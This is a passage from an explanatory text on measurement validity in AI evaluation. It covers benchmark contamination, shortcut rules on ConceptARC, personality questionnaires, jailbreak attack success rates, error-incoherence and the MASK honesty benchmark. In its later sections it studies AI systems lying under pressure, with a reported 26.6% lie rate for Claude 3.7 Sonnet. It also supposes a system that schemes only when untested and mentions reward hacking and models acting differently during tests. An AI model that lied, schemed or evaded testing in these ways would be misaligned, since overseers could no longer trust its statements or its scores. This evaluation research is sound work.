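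Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took unusual care over this. They had people write new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models, and kept 1,205 of them as a benchmark called GSM1k. They matched the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K, then checked the match in three ways:

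- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new problems may even be slightly easier.
- Two old language models that couldn't have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

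The third check addresses the possibility that people and models find different things hard. But both old models were weak at arithmetic, so the check might have missed a difference that matters to better models.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The gaps were most consistent among Mistral's models and Microsoft's Phi models. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger gaps (correlation about 0.6), which suggests that memory explains part of the drop. But Phi-2, whose score fell by 6 points, still solved more than half of the new problems, so it can't have been answering from memory alone.

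The leading models of 2024 showed almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either the developers kept GSM8K out of the training data or the models reasoned well enough not to need what they remembered. They prefer the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and the company probably didn't clean the data for that model alone. The formula above supports this explanation, since memory adds little when *p* is high. For the same reason, repeating the comparison with the leading models of 2026 would reveal little, because they are so good at grade-school arithmetic that memory could barely raise their scores.

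Testing a model on new problems detects only the advantage it gets from having seen particular items. A model trained on thousands of similar word problems will do well on both GSM8K and GSM1k, so comparing its scores can't show whether it could solve a different kind of problem. New problems also don't stay new, so Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first and held back some extra problems in case the rest leaked when sent to companies' models.

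### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also solve a new problem by a method the test's designers didn't intend. Beger and colleagues looked for this in ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which introduced the puzzles, GPT-4 solved fewer than 30% of the puzzles for 15 of the 16 concepts.

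Beger and colleagues gave 480 puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for the finished grid and the rule. The models saw each puzzle either as an image or as rows of digits that stood for colours. Team members then judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some other way, or didn't fit them. When four people independently judged the same 192 rules, any two agreed on about 85%.

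In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a strip. Claude's rule was to find the least common digits, sort them and take the second smallest. This gave the right colour only because of how digits were assigned to the colours. If a different digit stood for blue, the rule could fail even though the picture would be the same.

The table compares the percentages of correct grids and intended rules when the models could use programming tools. The percentages of intended rules for digits combine Beger and colleagues' figures for correct and incorrect grids.

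| Model | Digits: correct grids | Digits: intended rules | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

When the grids were given as digits, o3 produced many more correct grids than Claude but found the intended rule no more often. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, so its share of correct grids overstates how often it found the intended one. When the grids were given as images, the share of correct grids understates how often all three models found the intended rule. They often stated the right rule but got the grid's size or an object's position wrong, which is a failure of vision more than of abstraction.

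The answer format also affected the comparison. In a separate run with digits and no tools, Claude scored 60.2% when answers had to be in the requested format and 72.5% when any readable grid counted. The score for o3 was 77.1% either way, so most of its 17-point lead over Claude under the stricter rule came from formatting.

People's grids were correct 73% of the time, slightly less often than o3's with digits, and only about 7% of the correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. This control is incomplete because the researchers couldn't classify another 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids and had no rules for the wrong ones. People also saw only images, and Beger and colleagues accept that people given rows of digits might have used some of the same shortcuts. They reply that others had cited high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and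 that the models' rules undermine this claim whatever people would do with digits.

Whether an unintended rule counts against a model depends on the construct. o3 should get credit for its unintended rules if the construct is the ability to find any pattern that fits the examples, but not if it is the ability to recognize objects and their relations, which the designers wanted to measure.

#### Whether the stated rules can be trusted

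Beger and colleagues found that the models' grids matched their stated rules in more than 90% of cases, even when both were wrong. This makes the rules useful evidence of how a model reached its answer, but a model could still reach an answer in one way and then describe another rule that fits it. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's rule stayed in the same category for only about 55% of the puzzles, although the overall percentages hardly changed.

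Changing the digits is a more direct test because it doesn't rely on the model's statements. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol such as "&" or "#" and gave the puzzles to OpenAI's later model GPT-5.2. They used two related benchmarks and ran each version twice.

| Benchmark | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
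| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

When symbols replaced the digits that stand for colours, the average score on ARC-AGI-1 fell by about 14 points. Two runs of the same version differed by only about 4 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the drop. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on such puzzles had overfitted the model to the digits, but the symbols may also be harder for the model to read. An evaluator could test between these explanations by keeping the digits and shuffling which colour each one stands for. This would disrupt rules based on the order of the digits while leaving the text about as easy to read.

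#### New puzzles for newer models

ConceptARC's puzzles have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles about the same 16 concepts, and checked 1,600 of them by hand. The best of the openly available models they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. Comparing this result with Beger and colleagues' scores on the old puzzles can't show how much training on those puzzles raised scores, because the two studies tested different models and the new puzzles may differ in difficulty.

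The new set does provide a better check for unintended rules, because each puzzle has ten test grids. A model that found the right rule and applied it reliably would solve all ten. If it did this on 63% of puzzles and failed completely on the rest, it would score 63% whether one counts grids or fully solved puzzles. If its successes were spread at random over the grids, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues found that every model solved all ten in fewer than 24% of puzzles. On many puzzles, then, even the best models either had a rule that worked for only some of the grids or made mistakes applying the right one.

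## Checking that the measure still works for new systems and uses

The evidence that a test measures reasoning comes from particular models tested under particular conditions. That evidence may no longer apply if developers build a different kind of model or a company uses the scores for a new decision, even when the test itself is unchanged. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

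### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if systems with the same level of the construct have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. To check this, an evaluator can write a measurement model for each item and see whether its numbers are the same in every group. In a simple model with ability *T* and noise *e*,

item score = *a* + *bT* + *e*.

The intercept *a* is the expected score of a system with average ability, and the loading *b* is the number of marks that one more standard deviation of ability adds.

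Suppose a reasoning item worth 10 marks asks for the shortest route through five towns and gives the distances in miles and yards. One group of models was trained mostly on American text. The other was trained mostly on text that uses kilometres, and its models sometimes convert the units wrongly. In both groups *b* is 2, but *a* is 6 in the first and 5 in the second, so a model with average reasoning ability has an expected score of 6 in the first group and 5 in the second. If the other 19 items on the test are fair, models in the second group lose an average of 1 mark out of 200. If all 20 items use miles and yards, they lose an average of 20 marks, which makes them look half a standard deviation worse at reasoning than they are.

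A difference in *b* is harder to correct. Suppose *a* is 6 in both groups, but *b* is 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Models one standard deviation above average then have expected scores of 8 in the first group and 7 in the second, while models one standard deviation below average have expected scores of 4 and 5. The item favours strong models in the first group and weak models in the second, so adding a constant to one group's scores won't correct the difference.

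An evaluator can look for unfair items by matching models from the two groups that have about the same total score. If the second group's models do worse than their matches on the item about towns, that item is suspect. But this only works if most of the items are fair. If every item unfairly lowers the second group's score by one mark, models with the same total will do equally well on each item, and the disadvantage will look like lower ability. To detect it, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the test, such as scores on a version that gives distances in kilometres.

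*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) describes three levels of invariance, each of which permits more comparisons than the one before.

| Level | Equal in all groups | What an evaluator can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Loadings | The size of differences within one group and within another |
| Scalar | Loadings and intercepts | The groups' average ability |
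| Invariant uniqueness | Loadings, intercepts and the variance of the noise | Average ability and the precision of the scores |

Invariance can fail between AI models as well as between people and models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic and professional subjects, with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If training on legal texts raises a model's score in law by 10 percentage points, the model gets about 176 more questions right. It would have to improve by 58 points in chemistry to gain as many. The legal training would therefore raise the model's average as if the model had become more intelligent in general, though few people would say that it had.

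One reply is that benchmarks only need to rank models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* attributes this view to the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. He points out that when researchers recreated the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, the scores changed but the ranking of the models hardly did. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues accept this for models trained on the same data. Commercial language models are trained on different data, so the argument gives little support to their rankings.

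### Personality questionnaires for language models

Researchers often give language models questionnaires designed for people. Most personality questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They usually include opposing statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other.

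Sühr and colleagues compared the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 with those of about a million people. They reversed the scores for statements worded in the opposite direction, so that both kinds of statement should have the same average, and measured the gap between the two averages. Someone who strongly agrees with everything has a gap of 4 on the five-point scale. The average gap for people was close to 0, but GPT-4's was 0.6 and the other two models' were 1.5. GPT-4's result is only suggestive, because about one person in nine had a larger gap.

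They then asked the models to answer a second questionnaire as 100 different characters, such as someone who loves hiking. People's answers to this questionnaire separate into five traits, but none of the models' answers did. Sühr and colleagues also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how closely the answers within a trait agree. Llama 2's alpha was 0.94 when it could see its earlier answers, higher than the 0.87 for people. But a statistical model that assumes a single trait behind each set of answers fitted Llama 2's answers badly, scoring 0.49 on an index where 0.95 is acceptable.

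Scores on that index need a human comparison, because people's answers reached only 0.79, close to GPT-4's 0.78. When Sühr and colleagues divided each trait into three narrower ones, as the questionnaire's designers had, the fit improved to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. They could not formally test for invariance, because that requires a model that fits each group.

Two other studies had similar results. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) used a six-trait questionnaire and found a plausible structure in people's answers but mostly arbitrary factors in GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours*, found poor structure in models' answers to questionnaires about aggression, creativity and mood.

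#### Evidence in favour of the questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, each with 1,250 combinations of a short biography and instructions. In GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated 0.90 on average, about 0.5 higher than scores for different traits. In versions of Llama 2 that were not trained to follow instructions, the correlation was about 0. The stronger models' scores also correlated with their answers about emotions, values and creativity, much as people's do. When the researchers told a model to take on a certain personality, the social media posts it wrote changed to match.

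Serapio-García and colleagues didn't rely on factor analysis. They argued that the answers didn't vary randomly enough, because the same biographies recurred across prompts, and that their other checks were sufficient for scores that average the answers. In an exploratory analysis, more than 72% of the items belonged to the expected trait in the two strongest models, but fewer than 45% did in two others. Even in the strongest models, many items didn't behave as they do in people.

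According to St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García thinks validated tests are also necessary for regulation, because making rules is pointless if nobody knows what they measure. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* gives the opposing view that researchers should develop new tests based on how models differ from each other. A trait like anxiety may not apply to a model, and some traits of models may have no human equivalent.

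#### Differences between models

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers studied different kinds of variation. Serapio-García and colleagues compared one model playing many characters, so their results show that strong models can play a character consistently, but not that a questionnaire can tell which of two models is more extraverted when neither is playing a character.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, studied that second question with 56 models and 20,993 people. They separated each respondent's trait from response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the statement says. On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3,

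average answer to forward statements = trait + bias,

average answer to reversed statements = 6 − trait + bias.

A respondent with an extraversion level of 4 and no bias averages 4 on the forward statements and 2 on the reversed ones. A respondent with an extraversion level of 3 and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both. The two averages will therefore correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positively if they differ mainly in bias. If the correlation is ρ, bias accounts for (1 + ρ) / 2 of the variation between respondents.

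For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and 0.68 in models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% of the variation between models.

Meyer and colleagues also explain how the models' answers could look so reliable. They examined 29 scales and tasks, including some about taking risks. When almost all the items pointed the same way, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96, because a model biased toward high numbers gives consistent answers. When half the items were reversed, the answers hardly agreed.

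These percentages describe differences among the 56 models tested, so a different set would give different percentages. Forty-six were openly available models with at most 70 billion parameters. The other ten were commercial models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, and had about half as much bias as the open ones, but still more than twice as much as the average person. Newer models may have less bias. Meyer and colleagues conclude that these questionnaires mostly fail to measure lasting dispositions in models, not that models have none.

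Two later studies, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) and *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), report that models' profiles are fairly stable. The first finds that repeated tests contain information specific to each model, although it is harder to recognise a model from its answers in another language. Both studies leave open whether the profiles are valid measures of personality. Stability can't show that they are, because Meyer and colleagues found that response bias is stable too.

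An average close to the human one is also weak evidence. A model that answers "5" to every statement gets an average of 3 when half the statements are reverse-scored, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* cites human averages of 2.89 to 3.66 for the Big Five. Better evidence would come from using the scores to predict how models behave in conversations, then checking, for example, whether models with higher extraversion scores talk more or start more topics.

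### Comparing attack success rates

People who test the safety of AI systems often try to make a system do something it should refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a judge decides succeeded. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of such rates is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities that are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

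#### Equal procedures can give incomparable results

Two systems' rates may not be comparable even when both systems are tested with the same requests and the same judge. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both comply with half of the harmful requests, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly but makes different kinds of mistake about each system. The sensitivities and specificities below follow from their figures.

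| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Answers judged correctly | 80% | 80% |
| Expected reported rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe, although the two are equally safe by this definition. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that found a similar problem in practice. Judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but they rarely made this mistake with other models.

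The shared requests may also be a poor sample of harmful ones. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that one study had classified as violating OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for one request, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. A system that answers the two acceptable requests behaves properly, but its attack success rate goes up.

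#### Different procedures can give comparable results

The two conditions allow the evaluator to use different procedures for different systems. To compare A and B fairly, the evaluator can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction from the section on judges, with a separate sensitivity and specificity for each system. This gives (0.46 + 0.84 − 1) / 0.60 for A and (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 for B, both of which equal 50%.

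Two laboratories could also use different judges, such as human experts in one and a corrected AI judge in the other. Their rates would be comparable if both estimated the same quantity for the same population of requests with little remaining bias.

#### The number of attempts

Two rates with the same name may estimate different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method's rate was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the older method's rate on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success and the responses are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The difference between the reported rates therefore doesn't show that the new method was better.

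Which system looks safer can depend on the number of attempts. Suppose system C has a 10% chance of complying with any harmful request each time someone makes it, while system D always complies with the same 12% of harmful requests and never with the others.

| Attempts per request | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 12% |

Both rows could be accurate. Someone worried about users who ask once would prefer C, and someone worried about persistent attackers would prefer D. An evaluator who publishes the result of every attempt lets readers calculate the rate they need. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a comparison often cannot be corrected afterwards without such records.

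### Choosing and training systems by their scores

A measure can also become less useful because people use it to choose between systems. Suppose a developer saves 100 versions of a model during training and releases the one with the highest score on a reasoning benchmark. Differences in reasoning give the scores a standard deviation of 1 point. Differences in something irrelevant, such as how neatly the answers fit the scorer's format, add an independent standard deviation of 3 points. If both are normally distributed, the expected results are:

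| Versions compared | Best score above the average | Part due to reasoning | Part due to format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 points | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 7.9 points | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 12.2 points | 1.2 | 11.0 |

Choosing the best of 100 versions raises the score by about 8 points, but less than 1 of those points comes from better reasoning. The share due to reasoning is the square of the validity coefficient, here 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Comparing more versions leaves that share unchanged but widens the gap between the score and the reasoning it is supposed to represent.

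If the irrelevant part were random noise, running the chosen version again would remove most of the apparent gain. But the version keeps its good formatting, so its score would be about as high on every run. The gain would shrink to about 0.8 points on an equally difficult test where formatting made no difference. A developer can therefore estimate the real improvement with a second test that nobody uses to choose the version and that doesn't reward the same irrelevant property.

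The result is worse if versions with better formatting tend to reason less well. With a correlation of −0.5 between formatting and reasoning, the highest-scoring of 100 versions would score about 6.6 points above average, but its reasoning would be about half a point below average.

Training a system on a measure can undermine the measure more than using it to choose between versions of the system, because training can produce behaviour that none of the original versions had. If an AI judge gives extra marks for length, training a model to score well with it may produce longer answers than any the judge's designers tested. The judge's correlation with human ratings of ordinary answers wouldn't show how well it scores these longer ones. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* warns that new tests designed for AI would have this problem too, unless their designers control for it. Models that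 recognise a test may also behave differently during it than in ordinary use.

### Coding activity and finished software

Many people use a measure because it predicts something they care about, and a new tool can change that relationship. Suppose a software company counts coding activity, such as the number of changes its programmers make to the code, because activity has always risen and fallen with the number of releases. After the company gives its programmers an AI tool, activity rises by 150%, but releases rise by only 25%.

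If a team used to record 100 units of activity per release, it now records 250 units for every 1.25 releases, or 200 per release. A manager who still assumed 100 units per release would expect 2.5 releases from those 250 units.

The count of activity may be accurate but would still mismeasure productivity if the tool reduced the effort of writing code more than the effort of other work that goes into a release, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. Activity could still be a reasonable way to compare programmers who use the same tools, but not to compare those who use AI with those who don't, because the same amount of activity would lead to different amounts of finished software in the two groups.

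Releases are an imperfect measure too. A release can contain anything from a spelling fix to a year's work, so AI could have made releases larger as well as more frequent. Some of the extra code may also lead to releases later. The company therefore couldn't conclude that productivity rose by exactly 25%, but it would have good reason not to treat the 150% rise in activity as an equal rise in productivity.

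#### Outcome measures in randomized trials

A randomized trial can show whether access to AI changed an outcome, but not whether that outcome was the right one to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to measure the ability they want to draw conclusions about, such as coding competence or diagnostic reasoning, and warns against substitutes that are merely easy to score. Speed and the amount of text produced are risky measures because AI can increase both without improving anyone's skill.

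The guidance applies the two faults from the first section to such trials. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the outcome covers only the part of the work that AI makes easier, for example writing code but not maintaining it. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when AI raises scores by making answers longer or more fluent. With either fault, a rise in scores can't show that people became more capable.

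Suppose researchers randomly give half of a class access to AI and grade everyone's essays to measure understanding of history. The AI group averages 75 and the control group 65. The researchers could also interview a random sample from each group in person, without AI. If, among students whose essays scored 70, the control group averages 70 in the interview but the AI group averages 58, essay grades don't measure understanding the same way in both groups. The 10-point difference may still be a fair estimate of how much AI improves essays, which an employer who wants good reports might need to know.

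The results also depend on the version of the AI, the people and the tasks in the trial. The guidance recommends that researchers state which versions, people and tasks their conclusions cover, and what evidence they would need to extend those conclusions to others. For the history class, a trial with a newer model would need its own interviews, since the newer model might improve the essays more and the students' understanding less.

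## Two worked cases: incoherence and honesty in AI systems

Researchers have turned two everyday words, "incoherence" and "honesty", into scores for AI systems. Anyone can calculate the incoherence score exactly as defined, but critics deny that it measures incoherence. Developers first measured honesty by the share of a system's statements that were true, but this partly measures knowledge, and they needed a new kind of test to separate honesty from knowledge.

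### Incoherence as a share of error

Many people who worry about advanced AI imagine a system that pursues the wrong goal consistently and skilfully. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail like that or by acting inconsistently, as a disorganised person might. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

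error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers from separate runs scatter around that average. The score is the share of error that comes from variance,

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance),

with the variance and the error each added up over all the questions before dividing. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes in every run, and a score of 1 means that its errors come entirely from inconsistency.

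The simplest case is the coding benchmark SWE-bench, where Hägele and colleagues recorded which of a task's tests the model's code passed and measured error as the squared distance from passing them all. If the code passes a given test in a fraction *p* of runs, the error on that test is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The ratio of variance to error is therefore *p*.

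| Runs that pass the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The variance is the same in both rows, but the model that nearly always passes gets a score nine times as high.

Whole models can differ in the same way. Suppose model A has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while model B has 0.01 and 0.04. A's error-incoherence is 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25, and B's is 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.80. B scores as more incoherent, although its answers vary less than A's and its total error is an eighth as large.

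The score also depends on how people use the model. Averaging four answers divides the variance by four and leaves the bias unchanged, so B's score falls from 0.80 to 0.50. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that the variance of OpenAI's o4-mini fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers they averaged.

#### What the experiments found

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all of which are now well behind the leading models. Besides SWE-bench, the tasks included two multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU and GPQA, which has difficult science questions) and questions about AI risk, such as how a model would react to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used three versions of bias and variance based on the probabilities of the answers, and all three gave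 similar results.

On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with longer reasoning than the median for that question had higher error-incoherence than shorter runs, though they were right about as often.

The results on model size were mixed:

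| Setting | Error-incoherence in larger or more capable systems |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 on easy MMLU questions | Lower |
| Qwen3 on the hardest MMLU questions | About the same or higher, with a noisy trend |
| Small models trained to imitate an optimisation algorithm | Higher, because bias fell faster than variance |

The argument also draws on a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the second group wasn't judging how much of an entity's error comes from variance. A company may seem incoherent because its departments work against each other, which is different from giving varying answers to the same question. The survey would support the other results only if its coherence rankings agreed with measured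 error-incoherence for the same AI models.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They therefore want relatively more research on badly chosen training goals and on reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how developers score it.

#### The critics' objections

Critics on the forum LessWrong objected most strongly to the name. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0, which would make it perfectly coherent. A good poker player varies her play so opponents can't predict it, and she would look incoherent to anyone who compared each move with a single correct one.

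The score can also fail to detect a goal that a system pursues consistently. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to find the cheapest supplier. In some runs the agent favours the nearest supplier and in others the most famous one, but in each run it sticks to its choice through 50 steps. Error-incoherence is high because the outcomes vary between runs, even though the agent coherently pursues a wrong goal in every run. One of the paper's authors accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". He distinguished it from a model's error rate and from whether the errors within one run are consistent.

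Another critic accepts the main finding but objects that the score combines several kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of a warning it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for a warning it could have found, or understand the danger and go ahead anyway. Repeating the warning just before the decision should prevent only the first failure, and prompting the agent to ask for information should prevent the second. The critic predicts that the first kind will dominate in long tasks, but nobody can check this from the combined score.

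The experiments also leave other explanations open. For some questions, a short argument may be able to support only one answer, while a long argument can support several. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing runs on the same question can't exclude this.

Deliberately changing the length of the reasoning gives better evidence about cause and effect. When Hägele and colleagues raised the amount of reasoning that a model was allowed or told to do, error-incoherence on GPQA fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A larger allowance may also help a model detect mistakes, so this doesn't isolate the effect of length either. But it counts against reading the main finding as "longer reasoning makes models incoherent".

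Critics thought the paper's summary put too much weight on the cases where larger models scored higher on error-incoherence. They pointed out that for Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell with size on four of five groups of questions. They also doubted that the small models imitating an algorithm could reveal much about goals, because a small model that misses its target may just lack the ability to reach it.

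#### Sohl-Dickstein's reply

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's last author, replied that the critics were confusing the amount of error with its composition. Developers are working hard to reduce total error, but he wanted to know what the remaining failures will look like. In his view, a model whose small error is nearly all variance is much better than one with a consistent bias, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies of the model and over time. He also expects measured trends to predict how far more capable systems will behave better than thought experiments do.

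He agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it. Hägele and colleagues now call the quantity "error incoherence", explain that it concerns what errors look like, not how often they occur, and describe its relationship with model intelligence as "inconsistent". They also acknowledge that the method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended goals.

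Sohl-Dickstein is right that the composition of error is worth measuring. A bank that knows its software makes five mistakes a day would also want to know whether it makes the same five each day. But as the supplier example illustrates, variation between runs of one question doesn't show that a goal would change over time within a run.

His reply also depends on testing the system in conditions like those of its use. He says a scheming system would show up as bias, since it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. But a system that schemes only when nobody is testing it might have a squared bias of 0 in tests and a variance of 0.02 from occasional slips. Its error-incoherence would then be 1, the highest possible, even if in use it diverted money to the same account every time.

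#### Which objections concern what

Ordinary measurement errors also matter here, though critics said less about them. A coding test that rejects correct code, like many of those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, does so in every run, so it adds only to bias. If faulty tests or answer keys added 0.05 to each model's squared bias, model B's score would fall from 0.80 to 0.40, but model A's would fall only from 0.25 to 0.22. Faulty tests and keys account for a larger share of a better model's apparent errors, so they could explain some of the fall in error-incoherence on easy questions as models grow.

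| Objection | What it concerns | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty keys and tests add to bias | Accuracy | An audit of the items |
| The rise on the hardest questions may be noise | Accuracy | More questions and more model families |
| The ratio doesn't measure the coherent pursuit of goals | Construct | A narrower name, or a measure of goals |
| The ratio merges different failures | Construct | A separate score for each cause |
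| Longer reasoning may reflect the questions | Inference | Experiments that change only the length |
| Systems may act differently in use, or when they are far more capable | Inference | Tests in realistic use, repeated on newer models |

None of the construct objections shows that the calculation is wrong. Only the accuracy objections matter for the claim that a certain share of o4-mini's error on GPQA came from variance, but the claim about industrial accidents holds only if all six objections can be answered.

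### Honesty and knowledge

An honest speaker says what she believes, and a knowledgeable one believes what is true. Suppose someone asks four models for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

| The model believes | The model says | True? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | No |
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | No |

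The first model sincerely repeats a common error, and the second knowingly misstates a fact, perhaps to please a user who has bet on Sydney. A score that counts true statements gives both 0. It also gives full marks to the fourth model, which tried to lie but said something true because it had the facts wrong.

On yes-or-no questions, suppose a model has the right belief about a share *k* of the facts and says what it believes in a share *h* of its answers, whether or not the belief is right. Then

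share of true statements = *kh* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *h*).

A model that knows 95% of the facts but lies in 20% of its answers makes true statements 77% of the time, while a perfectly honest model that knows 70% of the facts does so 70% of the time. Ranking the two by how often their statements are true therefore puts the dishonest model first.

TruthfulQA, published in the early 2020s, is the best-known score of this kind. It tests whether models repeat plausible misinformation. At first, larger models did worse because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, but still larger models reversed the trend. By the time of the Safetywashing study, TruthfulQA scores closely tracked general capability. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, complain that developers often present tests of truthfulness as tests of honesty. They cite a 2023 document in which Anthropic defined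 its honesty evaluations as checking for "accurate and factual information". TruthfulQA's name is reasonable, since a truthful answer is a true one, but it was a mistake to read its scores as evidence about lying.

### How MASK measures honesty

Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. Detecting one requires two measurements, of the statement and of the belief. Their benchmark has 1,500 items, of which they keep 500 private. One item could use the proposition that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The procedure then works like this:

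1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to lie. In an invented example, a politician's office asks for a press release on how his policies all but ended poverty by 2020.
2. Under a neutral prompt, the model answers a direct question about the proposition three times, and two related questions once each.
3. A second language model, acting as judge, reads each answer and records whether it affirms the proposition, denies it or does neither.
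4. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they don't, the model has "no belief" about the proposition.
5. A program compares the statement in the press release with the belief. It records a lie if they conflict and an honest answer if they match. If the release avoids the issue, it records an evasion.
6. The program also compares the belief with the truth, which gives a separate score for knowledge.

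The first model in the Australia example would now count as honest and ignorant, and the second as knowledgeable and dishonest. The procedure skips the neutral questions for items whose prompt supplies the relevant facts.

Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models, all from early 2025 or earlier. The last column below is calculated from their figures and leaves out evasions and missing beliefs.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasion or no belief | Correct beliefs | Lies among clear answers |
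|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% | 36% |
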